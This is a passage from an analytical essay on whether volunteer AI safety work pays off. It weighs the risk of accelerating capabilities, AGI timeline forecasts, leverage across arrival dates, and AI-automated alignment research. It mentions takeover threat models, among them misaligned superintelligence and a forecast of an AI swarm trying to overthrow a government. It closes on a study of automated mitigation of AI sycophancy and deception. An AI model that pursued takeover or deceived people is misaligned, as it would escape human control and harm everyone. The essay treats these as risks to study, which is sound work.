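| 60% | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Some people who favour safety work would put themselves near the top of the table. Schmied gives about a 60% chance that AI safety efforts have been good overall so far, but says he could easily change his mind. He also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, who is excited to work in AI safety but thinks the odds of doing good rather than harm are "worse than 51/49". Both judgements are about broad efforts, and a particular project, such as checking whether a published result holds, could have much better odds.

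Near the break-even point, a small increase in confidence can greatly increase the expected gain. If the possible harm is twice the possible benefit, raising p, the probability that the work helps, from 70% to 80% quadruples the expected gain. A volunteer might manage that by spending a few days finding out who would use the result and what for.

Most contributions probably have no effect. They make the average gain much smaller but don't move the break-even point, because the sign of the average depends only on the contributions that help or harm. For example, if 90% do nothing, 7% each produce a gain of g, and 3% each do harm of 2g, the average gain is 0.07g − 0.06g, or 0.01g.

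### Can one volunteer do much harm?

Companies rarely adopt a single volunteer's work widely enough for it to speed up AI, but they also have to adopt it for it to make AI safer. If the chance of adoption is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm and the expected benefit both shrink by a factor of 1,000. A low chance of adoption therefore doesn't make a contribution worthwhile if it would do more harm than good when everyone used it.

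The claim that someone else would have done the work anyway applies to its benefits as well as its harms. In the RLHF dispute, one commenter argued that if the claim was true, Christiano's work made no difference either way. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot and is the main effect of most science and engineering. But then bringing the harm forward matters too. Another commenter, on Ngo's essay, called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to take credit for the good effects and assume that the bad ones would have happened anyway.

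Companies may also adopt helpful results less often than harmful ones, because a method that makes a product more useful earns money, while one that only makes it safer may cost money. For example, a volunteer's result might have a 70% chance of helping if adopted and a 30% chance of doing an equal amount of harm. If companies adopted 1% of the helpful results and 3% of the harmful ones, the expected harm would outweigh the expected help by 9 to 7.

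The sizes of the two fields are a better defence for the volunteer. Christiano argued that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and aren't trying to speed it up, so they can account for only a small part of its progress. On the fixed-stock calculation, 60 productive hours bring S about 14 minutes closer, because only about 1,100 people work on safety. Glass.ai counted more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies. If the volunteer's 60 hours also counted in full as work for those companies, they would bring C only about 1.4 minutes closer. (Not all of the employees do research, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.)

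This protects ordinary contributions but not widely used ones. A trick that saves each of those 11,000 employees three and a half minutes would bring C about 15 minutes closer, which more than cancels the volunteer's 14 minutes.

Outsiders sometimes find such tricks. According to Ngo, an independent researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason in writing before it answers) more than a year before it became common. He understands that she didn't publicise it widely because she worried about speeding up AI. A member of a research group in Prague, Alignment of Complex Systems, describes a similar choice. In early 2023 the group discussed how language models were held back by having no space to think, decided not to write about it, and went on with theoretical work. The group then had trouble keeping people and raising money, and the member says researchers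 get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

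## The case that short timelines leave too little time

The argument is that most volunteer work will come too late, even if it would otherwise help and do no harm. A volunteer has to learn the field, finish a project, publish it and wait for a developer to use it. Arrival, the moment when misaligned AI could cause irreversible harm, may come before then, and work that nobody is using by that point will not help. Shorter timelines also leave room for fewer contributions, even from people who work quickly.

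### How long a contribution takes

Suppose a newcomer spends three months on a course, four on a project and two on writing it up, then waits six months for somebody at an AI company to read the result and try it. The whole process takes 15 months, and could easily take 21 if the newcomer has to wait for the next round of a fellowship.

Plenty of useful work skips some of these steps. An experienced programmer can fix a bug in an auditing tool without taking a course, and the tool's users get the fix when they next update it. Apart's participants already had a user for their test tasks, because METR had requested the tasks. People who start with training may also need less than 15 months, if Kairos is right that its most promising participants take five to nine months to have an impact.

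Other contributions can't be hurried. A doctorate, a book or a new research field takes years, and theoretical work may too if its steps must be done in order.

### Forecasts of different things

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are hard to compare because forecasters have different systems in mind. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, avoids this problem by naming separate milestones. The first is an Automated Coder. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

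Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, forecasts when "transformative AI" will arrive. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader objected that these thresholds are vague and that people will argue for years about whether AI has crossed them. Ord agreed, but replied that he wants to know when the work has to be finished. He said that if he forecast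 a precise milestone instead, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, he would still have to estimate how its date relates to that deadline.

Ord's definition is the closest to the arrival of superintelligence. An Automated Coder could write all of a company's software and still be unable to overpower anyone, so a volunteer who treats its arrival date as the deadline has probably set the deadline too early.

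The table also includes forecasts by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who commented under the forum version of *Broad Timelines*; the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel; and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI whom Ord cites as a good example of long timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, appears twice. His forecast for superintelligence comes from an interview reported in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, an article in the Turkish daily Sözcü.

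| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Median 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
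| Kokotajlo, before November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 50% by 2029 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as quickly as a person | Median 2032 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

The definitions explain only some of the spread. Erdil and Greenblatt would still disagree if they were forecasting the same thing.

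Forecasts also change quickly. Over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five, according to a graph that Ord reproduces from 80,000 Hours. The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for the automation of remote work was once 2027, but he had moved it later by the time *AI 2027* came out. In the first months of 2026, he moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

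### What changed in November 2026

On 5 November, METR published a report based on the 11 weeks that four of its researchers had spent inside Anthropic. They estimated that the company is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for around 80% of the speed-up. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Five days after the report, he and his colleagues responded with the newest forecasts, all of which said that one would probably arrive in 2027.

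METR's estimate is rough, and its researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Two years of progress at the old rate would take about 18 months at the lower figure and eight months at the higher one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't narrow the range. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the evidence was proprietary. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

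Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in AI capability within a year or two. He thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. According to Mother Jones, most people in the safety community still expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that forecasts should have shifted to earlier dates but worries that some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

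In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam rejects the evidence behind many of the fast forecasts. Those forecasts rely on the length of the tasks AI can complete in benchmarks, where a program can check each answer. Work inside OpenAI and Google is messier, and Naam finds that AI manages much shorter tasks there. The length of the real OpenAI tasks that AI can complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts predict. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures, and METR's report is about Anthropic. AI could be speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal while still failing at most long tasks at OpenAI and Google.

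All the AI Futures Project forecasts are also conditional. Since August, they have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and in November they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. A volunteer needs to know when superintelligence will actually arrive, which will be later if governments or companies slow development.

### The share of value that survives

Let L be a project's lag and T the time until arrival. If late work is worthless, and work that is in time keeps its full value, the expected share that survives is

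P(T > L)

or the probability that arrival comes later than the lag. A project that takes five years, when there is a 20% chance of arrival within five years, keeps 80% of the value it would have had with unlimited time. If it would otherwise have added 2 in a million to the chance of safety, it now adds 1.6 in a million on average.

Ord applies this calculation to writing a book. Planning the book, finding a publisher and writing it take years. The publisher then needs more time, and it takes another year or more for enough people to read it. He estimates about five years in total, and about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. He might regret having started, but the chance of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only about a fifth.

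He had faced the same decision before. When he began *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he wasn't sure he should, because AGI might have been too close. There turned out to be time, and he now meets people working on the biggest risks who say the book inspired them. (This is a single case, and we only hear about it because arrival didn't come first.)

### Why Ord's distribution is so wide

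Ord thinks the usual debate between short and long timelines is a mistake, and that most people should have "broad timelines" instead.

The first is disagreement among experts. Many well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, have studied the question and reached different answers. Someone confident of a narrow range of years must think that hardly any of these people see the matter more clearly, even though among equals the other person sees it more clearly about half the time.

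Ord's second reason is that experts are very uncertain. In March, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly everything, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. He also gave a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. For superintelligence, his 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2195. In Epoch AI's 2023 collection of leading estimates, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

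A single number hides how uncertain the forecast is. Most people who hear "four years" will assume it means three to five, and will start complaining soon after the date has passed. Ord imagines a policymaker who listens to Kokotajlo's full forecast and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord considers that a better summary than "four years", and a fair summary of his own forecast too.

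The argument from disagreement doesn't show that timelines are long. Greenblatt notes that giving weight to other experts makes his median somewhat later but also raises his probability of very early arrival. Disagreement among experts doesn't mean their views deserve equal weight. If METR's researchers have seen evidence inside Anthropic that Ord and Erdil haven't, the researchers' view deserves more weight on that point. Ord also gave his forecast eight months before METR's report.

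When Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in July, he kept the 2038 median but said he couldn't rule out nine months. He expects a longer wait partly because even a superintelligent system may start out like a brilliant graduate, with the ability to run a company but none of the experience. He thinks gaining that experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This argument may be less reassuring about when superintelligence arrives than about how soon it changes the economy, because a misaligned system might not need decades of experience to do serious damage.

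Ord also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse. If experts tell a mayor that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't assume it won't and carry on as before. A volunteer who would like to spend five years on a doctorate may be tempted to believe superintelligence will arrive in 2038 because that date is convenient, just as someone who wants to give up may be tempted to believe it will arrive in 2027.

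### Three lags under three distributions

Ord's forecast gives a 10% chance of arrival within three years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 100. The "broad" column below joins these three points with a smooth curve, assuming that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve that is wider above the median than below it. The curve gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, close to Ord's own estimate of 1 in 5.

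The slow and fast columns use the same curve, stretched or squeezed, because Ord observes that forecasters' distributions tend to share a shape. The slow column has a median of 19 years, to match Erdil's 2045. The fast column has a median of two years, which would fit a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027 and arrival about a year later. It gives a 10% chance of arrival within six months and a 10% chance that arrival takes more than about 17 years. The last column gives the three distributions equal weight.

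| Lag | Fast (median 2 years) | Broad (median 12 years) | Slow (median 19 years) | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| Two years | 50% | 95% | 98% | 81% |
| Five years | 29% | 79% | 89% | 66% |

A project with a three-month lag keeps almost all its value in every column. The argument that volunteering is pointless because superintelligence is coming soon therefore doesn't apply to such projects, unless "soon" means within weeks. Even the newcomer's work, with a 15-month lag, keeps 67% of its value on the fast distribution. If volunteer work changes almost nothing, it is mostly because the contributions are small or nobody adopts them, which would be equally true if superintelligence were 50 years away.

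A five-year project, by contrast, keeps most of its value if Ord's broad distribution is right but loses most of it on the fast distribution. Delays also matter more on the fast distribution. If a project slips from one year to two, the share of its value that it keeps drops from 74% to 50%, compared with a drop from 99% to 95% on the broad distribution.

The broad and slow columns also overstate the prospects of some long projects, because a project can finish before superintelligence arrives and still be useless. Ord points out that there were no large language models nine years before he wrote his essay. A five-year study of the quirks of today's models might finish in time but describe systems nobody uses any more. The 79% applies better to work that doesn't depend on the details of current models, such as training researchers or founding a field.

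### If the median is two or three years

People with short timelines have a good reply to Ord's book. The 80% figure follows from his forecast, so anyone who rejects the forecast has no reason to accept the figure. If the same curve has a median of three years, a five-year project keeps 38% of its value. It keeps 29% if the median is two years and 17% if it is one year.

Even those shares depend on the curve's long tail of late dates, which is taken from Ord. If the fast distribution were no wider above its median than below it, the five-year project would keep only 20% of its value. In March, well before METR's report, Kokotajlo's median was already four years away, so his forecast left a five-year project with less than half its value.

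A slow project could still be the better choice if its results would be much more valuable. On the fast distribution, a five-year project must be worth more than 3.3 times as much as a three-month project that takes the same number of hours, compared with 1.3 times on Ord's distribution. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for early arrival, because people's best option is often several times better than the next. With a median of two years, it would presumably remain the best much less often. Ord's best example of a slow project with a large payoff is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It had more than 10,000 members 17 years after he and Will MacAskill launched it in 2009, and hardly any project could grow that much in two years.

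A slowdown would help slow projects, but perhaps the slowest ones less. If there is a 1 in 4 chance that governments delay superintelligence by three years, then under the fast distribution, a two-year project's chance of finishing before it arrives rises from 50% to about 62%. A five-year project's chance rises only from 29% to 34%.

One of Ord's commenters argues instead that if short timelines make researchers unlikely to solve alignment in time, working on it looks less attractive than working to delay superintelligence. That could be a reason for some volunteers to change what they work on, but not for any of them to stop volunteering.

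### Whether late work counts for nothing

The calculation assumes that a project loses all its value at arrival and none before. Both assumptions are too simple.

Some late work will still be useful. AI systems might finish research that people leave incomplete, or arrival might turn out to be a gradual process during which developers can still change course. Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers walk into, where nobody can name the step at which the haze became cloud. He expects arrival to disrupt later plans, which is milder than making them worthless. If late work keeps a fraction k of its value, the expected share that survives becomes

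P(T > L) + k × P(T ≤ L)

If k is 0.2, a five-year project keeps 43% of its value under the fast distribution instead of 29%. Someone who thinks arrival will probably mean extinction or a permanent loss of control should set k near zero.

The second assumption errs in the opposite direction, because it counts a tool that researchers start using a week before arrival as in time, though it can't do much good in a week. Suppose a volunteer finishes a tool in three months and people would then use it for two years. On the fast distribution, the tool is almost certainly ready before arrival, but arrival cuts its useful life by nearly a third on average, so it keeps 69% of its value instead of 97%. A contribution that does all its good at once, such as a warning that prevents a company from making a particular mistake, loses far less.

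### Fewer years, fewer contributions

A volunteer who spends six months learning and then finishes a project every three months will complete six projects if arrival is two years away, and 38 if it is ten years away. Early arrival therefore reduces what volunteering achieves in total, but it doesn't make the first project less useful. Someone deciding whether to spend the next three months on a replication has the same three months either way, and anything else they might do for AI safety in that time faces the same deadline. Some people argue that each contribution counts for more if arrival is early, but Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes this.

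Early arrival reduces beginners' contributions the most, because it leaves them less time to improve. Hazem assumes that a beginner's productivity rises from 30% to 70% of an average researcher's after two years. On that assumption, a beginner working full-time would do the equivalent of 0.6 years of an average researcher's work if superintelligence arrived after two years and 6.2 years' worth if it arrived after ten, or about a tenth of the work in a fifth of the time. An experienced engineer who can start at 70% would lose output only in proportion to the lost time, and so has less reason to be put off by a forecast of 2028.

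## The case that work for early arrival counts for more

If superintelligence arrives early, everyone will have had less time to work on alignment, and fewer people will have worked on it. Each volunteer's contribution will therefore be a larger share of the total. This is the main argument for giving early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify. The argument is about leverage, meaning how much good a given effort does if superintelligence arrives on a particular date.

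At 21% growth a year, the safety field's total of about 6,300 researcher-years will reach 9,200 in two years and 62,000 in twelve. If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more hour of work is inversely proportional to the total when superintelligence arrives. An hour of work today is therefore worth 6.7 times as much if arrival is two years away as if it is twelve.

An unlikely date can therefore dominate the calculation. If each possible date in Toby Ord's broad distribution, which has a median of 12 years, is weighted by 1/x, half of the hour's expected value comes from arrival within four years, although the chance of that is only about 15%. A five-year project keeps 38% of its value, compared with 79% without the weighting, because it misses the cases in which work counts most. It would have to be worth about 2.6 times as much as a quick project to be the better choice, up from 1.3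 times.

All this depends on diminishing returns. Without them, nobody gains leverage from the field being small.

### Two models from 2015

Cotton-Barratt compared the case where roughly human-level AI arrives between 2015 and 2035 with the case where it arrives in the following 50 years. He left out later dates because he thought current work probably matters less for them. He also treated early and late AI as separate problems, since the best way to prepare may differ between them.

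His first model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. The value of an extra hour on either problem is then the probability of facing that problem, times the relevance of present work to it, divided by all the work it will ever receive. Dividing the early value by the late one gives

(p_early/p_late) × (n_early/n_late) × (r_late/r_early)

where p is the probability, n the relevance and r the total work. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for their guesses and took the medians:

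- The odds of early against late arrival were 0.22, or about 18% to 82%.
- Present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, because people have a better idea of what will help with AI that comes soon.
- The late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total.

The result is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but an hour spent preparing for early arrival was worth about three times as much as an hour spent preparing for late arrival.

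The second model assumes that all growth in the field comes from work already done. Future work then doesn't affect the comparison, which depends on how much work each problem has received so far. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues guessed that the late problem had received three times as much as the early one, which makes an hour spent on early arrival worth about two-thirds as much as an hour spent on late arrival (0.22 × 3 = 0.66).

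The answer reverses mainly because a factor of 10 becomes a factor of 3. The second model also leaves out relevance, and restoring that factor of 1.5 would make the two almost exactly equal. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the models because both are deliberately extreme. A volunteer who fixes a bug in a testing tool is close to the first model, while one who teaches an introductory course is closer to the second. Cotton-Barratt concludes that work for late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts more work, and that people doing it should aim to attract more.

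Cotton-Barratt's inputs were guesses by a handful of colleagues. He had eight guesses for the odds, ranging from 0.17 to 1.7, and only five for each of the other factors. The guesses for how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying all the lowest guesses in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying all the highest gives 153. He says that using a different person's guesses might turn a definite preference for early work into a definite preference for late work. His firmest conclusion is that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude.

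### Why the average size of the field misleads

Even someone who forecasts the field's growth well can easily get the factor of 10 wrong. An hour's value is proportional to 1/x, so the comparison needs the expected value of 1/x, as Cotton-Barratt notes. Dividing 1 by the expected value of x gives a different answer, sometimes by a wide margin.

Suppose arrival is decades away, and the total amount of alignment work by then is equally likely to be no larger than it would be with early arrival or 10,000 times larger. An hour's work then has about half the expected value it would have with early arrival, because there is a 50% chance that it keeps its full value. Dividing by the average total, which is about 5,000 times larger, would give a value 2,500 times too low. People who expect governments to eventually spend heavily on alignment should therefore still care about the chance that governments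 won't.

A less extreme case is enough to reverse the 2015 result. Suppose the late problem is equally likely to receive the same amount of work as the early one or 19 times as much. The average is 10 times as much, as in the first model, but the expected value of 1/x is the same as if the late problem were certain to receive 1.9 times as much. The first model then gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 1.9, or 0.63, instead of 3.3.

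The field's growth rate is also uncertain, and slow projects would keep more of their value if it were lower. Under Ord's distribution, a five-year project keeps 58% of its value if the field stays at about 1,100 people, compared with 38% if the field grows by 21% a year.

The comparison also depends on whether old work is still useful when superintelligence arrives. If only work from the last ten years before arrival matters, and the field never grows, then the amount of useful work is the same for arrival in 2036 as in 2086, so the total gives early arrival no advantage. But an hour worked today would be useless for arrival in 2086, so the relevance factor still favors early arrival. Someone who thinks alignment work goes out of date quickly should set that factor well above 1.5.

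### The same models with present-day odds

The odds have changed a lot since 2015. The table replaces only the odds, using the slow, broad and fast distributions from the discussion of short timelines. It keeps the boundary at 2035, the late period up to 2085 and the other median guesses.

| Distribution | Odds of early against late arrival | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median guesses in 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
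| Slow (median 19 years) | 0.48 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Broad (median 12 years) | 0.90 | 14 | 2.7 |
| Fast (median 2 years) | 5.1 | 76 | 15 |

Under both models, work for early arrival now counts for more, even on the slow distribution. But "early" here covers everything up to 2035, which is a long time for a volunteer choosing a project. If the boundary is five years from now, the broad distribution gives odds of 0.34. The first model then gives 5.0 and the second gives 1.0, so work that makes the field grow is worth about the same either way.

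The other guesses are probably out of date too. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought early arrival had received too little attention. Most safety organisations now experiment on existing language models, which mostly prepares for AI that resembles them, so people may have done more work on the early problem than on the late one. If they have done twice as much, the 3 in the second model becomes 0.5, and with the broad distribution and the 2035 boundary the result falls from 2.7 to 0.45. The first model is less sensitive to this change. With the same odds, it favours work for late arrival only if the early problem ends up with about a third more work in total than the late one, which is hard to imagine because people would have much more time to work on the late one.

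### What success is worth on different dates

The comparison so far assumes that preventing a catastrophe is worth the same whenever AI arrives. In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question this. They imagine AI companies fully automating their research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

In the 2027 scenario, the world is much like today's, the current leading American companies probably get there first, and capabilities then rise very quickly. By 2035, governments and businesses have had almost a decade to get used to AI, and later progress is probably slower. By 2045, China is about as likely as the United States to lead. The safety community has had 20 more years to learn, but it may have less influence over the projects that matter.

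Taylor and MacAskill value work against AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. To estimate how good that future would be, each guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. These were the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people in control of nearly everything), avoiding other catastrophes such as a great-power war, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding later failures of moral reasoning or of bargaining between groups. The product is roughly the chance of a near-best future.

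| Estimate by | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

A future without takeover is thus worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one on Taylor's numbers, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. If someone could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would have to cut it by more than 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 scenario for 2027 to offer higher leverage. Forethought's note does not cover how likely each date is.

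These ratios are small beside the effect of the field's growth. Eight more years of growth at 21% make each hour worth 4.6 times less, which outweighs a factor of 1.54. The ratios are also weakly supported, because most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two probabilities about values and moral reasoning. Taylor calls her numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he feels especially unsure about the one for moral reasoning. They add that estimating on another day might have put the 2027 scenario on top. They put more weight on the general point that a safer AI is worth more if other things also go well.

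The note also lists effects that the field's growth rate doesn't account for. Early arrival probably means a higher risk of takeover, so there is more risk to remove. Safety researchers have close ties to the companies now leading, which makes those companies more likely to adopt their ideas. This matters to volunteers, whose results often reach a company through someone who works there. A government project, or a Chinese one, might be much harder to reach. On the other hand, today's language models learn a lot about human values from human writing, so early AI might be unusually easy to align. And if arrival is late, the safety community will have had longer to grow and to work out what to do.

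### Experienced researchers, funders and beginners

Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should plausibly concentrate on early arrival, because skilled people will be scarcer than money if AI comes soon. It thinks funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, and with more time funders might be able to pay for AI systems that do research and that people can keep under control.

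People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing AI takeover, for example by making AI-assisted coups harder, should tentatively focus on scenarios where superintelligence arrives later, such as in 2045. Their work helps only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, which Taylor and MacAskill think is more likely if superintelligence arrives late.

The note doesn't cover where a beginner belongs, but Hazem's assumptions about productivity (30% of an average researcher's for two years, then 70%) allow a rough estimate. A full-time beginner would do the equivalent of 0.3 years of an average researcher's work by the end of 2027 and 5.5 years by the end of 2035, or 18 times as much. Each unit of work has 4.6 times less effect on the risk at the later date, so the beginner's total effect would be about four times as large if arrival comes in 2035 as it would be if arrival comes in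 2027. For an experienced researcher who works at 70% throughout, it would be about twice as large.

Both achieve more in total if arrival is late, because they have nine years instead of one. But the beginner's prospects depend more on late arrival, since the coming year makes up only 5% of what the beginner would do by 2035, compared with 11% for the experienced researcher. Beginners therefore seem more like funders than like experienced researchers, because they will have the most leverage some years from now.

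This comparison doesn't make a beginner's next hour less useful. An hour that produces something useful before the end of 2027 helps whether superintelligence arrives then or in 2035, and is worth 4.6 times as much in the first case. An hour of preparation loses its value if it produces results only after arrival. A programmer who is new to alignment but can repair a safety tool this month counts as an experienced worker for that task.

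### Planning for the worlds in which one can succeed

Work can have high leverage only if success is possible. Some people think alignment is nearly hopeless if superintelligence arrives in two years, so they plan only for the case in which it takes much longer. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends a similar approach to people who think AI will probably kill everyone. The idea comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player looks for "outs", the few cards that could still win the game, and plays as though one of them will come up.

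A volunteer who wants to maximise expected value can ignore scenarios in which nothing they could do would help, however likely those scenarios are. All the volunteer's options are equally good in such a scenario, so it can't affect the choice between them. The same is true of scenarios in which everything turns out well regardless.

It is a mistake to ignore a scenario because one's favourite plan fails in it, since a different plan might help. Suppose a ten-year project would add 10 in a million to the chance of safety if arrival is late, and nothing if it is early. A short project would add 4 in a million in either case. If late arrival has a probability of 30%, the long project adds 3 in a million on average and the short one adds 4. Someone who assumes late arrival would compare 10 with 4 and choose the long project, even though it adds less on average.

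A subtler error is to plan for the arrival date that is most likely given that humanity survives. That is the date for which success is most common, but it may not be the one for which more work would do the most good. Suppose there is a 60% chance of early arrival with a 5% chance of success, and a 40% chance of late arrival with a 50% chance of success. Arrival is late in 87% of the cases where things go well, so someone planning by that figure would work almost entirely on late arrival, even if work for early arrival would do more good.

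The value of a contribution depends on how much it changes the chance of success, p. If it multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor, it changes p in proportion to p(1 − p). Improving the odds by 1% adds about 25 in 10,000 when p is 50%, but only about 5 in 10,000 when p is 5%. This gives work for late arrival a large advantage if success is more likely in that case. But the field is smaller if arrival is early, so each contribution can improve the odds by more, which can cancel that advantage.

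| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 0.25 |
| Relative value of an hour, from the size of the field | 4.6 | 1 |
| Relative value of the future | 1 | 1.29 to 1.54 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.15 |

With these numbers, which are only an illustration, the two cases are about equally important, so it would be a mistake to plan almost entirely for late arrival or entirely for early arrival. The result depends heavily on the chance of success if arrival is early. If that chance were 20% instead of 5%, work for early arrival would be worth about three times as much as work for late arrival. If it were 1%, work for early arrival would be worth only about a fifth as much. Two people with the same forecast can therefore reasonably choose different work because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

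Conditioning on success gets more dangerous each time someone does it. In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one reader warns that after doing this a couple of times "you're just living in a fantasy world". A volunteer might assume that arrival is late (30% likely), that a method tested on small models also works on large ones (20%), and that a company will adopt it (10%). Each assumption is reasonable to explore, but if they are independent, all three hold only about 0.6% of the time. To match the expected value of a project that needs none of them, the volunteer's project has to be about 170 times as valuable when they hold.

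The essay warns against assuming that an unlikely but clever scheme will work. Its author thinks any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and that working on one of them is legitimate even if the others look unlikely. This is sound as long as volunteers multiply the estimated value of their work by the chance that the others succeed.

Other commenters point out that a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody knows every way AI could turn out well. Someone convinced that only one way is left may find a reckless plan rational and ruin other possibilities without noticing them. One commenter advises keeping things simple, for example by volunteering on an existing project.

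Fear of regret can distort the choice in either direction. Cotton-Barratt suspected in 2015 that people avoided work for early arrival because they would look silly for spending years on it if AI didn't come soon. He also worried that a large, confident effort of this kind could discredit later warnings. In an interview summarised in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord describes the opposite fear, that people avoid slow projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made years of their work obsolete. He agrees that work for early arrival is more neglected and more concrete, but thinks a five-year project can lose half its expected value and still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good.

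## What human contributions are worth once AI systems do alignment research

AI systems could make a volunteer's contribution almost worthless. If they have made the field a hundred times faster by the time the research is finished, a volunteer's 60 productive hours will save about nine seconds instead of 14 minutes.

This argument assumes that an hour of AI work can replace an hour of the volunteer's, that people can trust the results, and that AI systems capable of alignment research will be available early enough to finish it before superintelligence arrives.

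### What nine seconds could be worth

Even if all this is true, saving nine seconds may matter as much as saving 14 minutes did. If developers don't wait for safety, the outcome depends on whether safety research finishes before someone can build superintelligence. AI that speeds up safety research a hundredfold may speed up capabilities research just as much, which would shrink a two-year gap between those dates to a week. Saving nine seconds would then have the same chance of deciding the outcome as saving 14 minutes had before, about 2 in a million. If developers do wait, though, people would get the safe system only nine seconds sooner.

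AI may not speed up capabilities and alignment research equally. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* fears that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate, because developers can measure capabilities objectively, for instance by revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. In that case alignment research would probably finish late, whether or not a volunteer contributed nine seconds.

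The loss is also smaller if returns are logarithmic, because an hour's value then depends on the total work done before superintelligence arrives, not on the rate of work at that point. Suppose people do 15,000 researcher-years of work, and AI systems then add 110,000 a year, a hundred times today's rate. If superintelligence arrives a year after the AI systems start, which roughly fits the fast forecasts, the volunteer's hour is worth about an eighth of what it would have been without AI. If it arrives after a month, the hour keeps 62% of its value. The AI systems would have to work at that rate for more than 13 years to reduce the hour's value to a hundredth.

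### Problems with a score

The best evidence that AI can replace alignment researchers comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure:

- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
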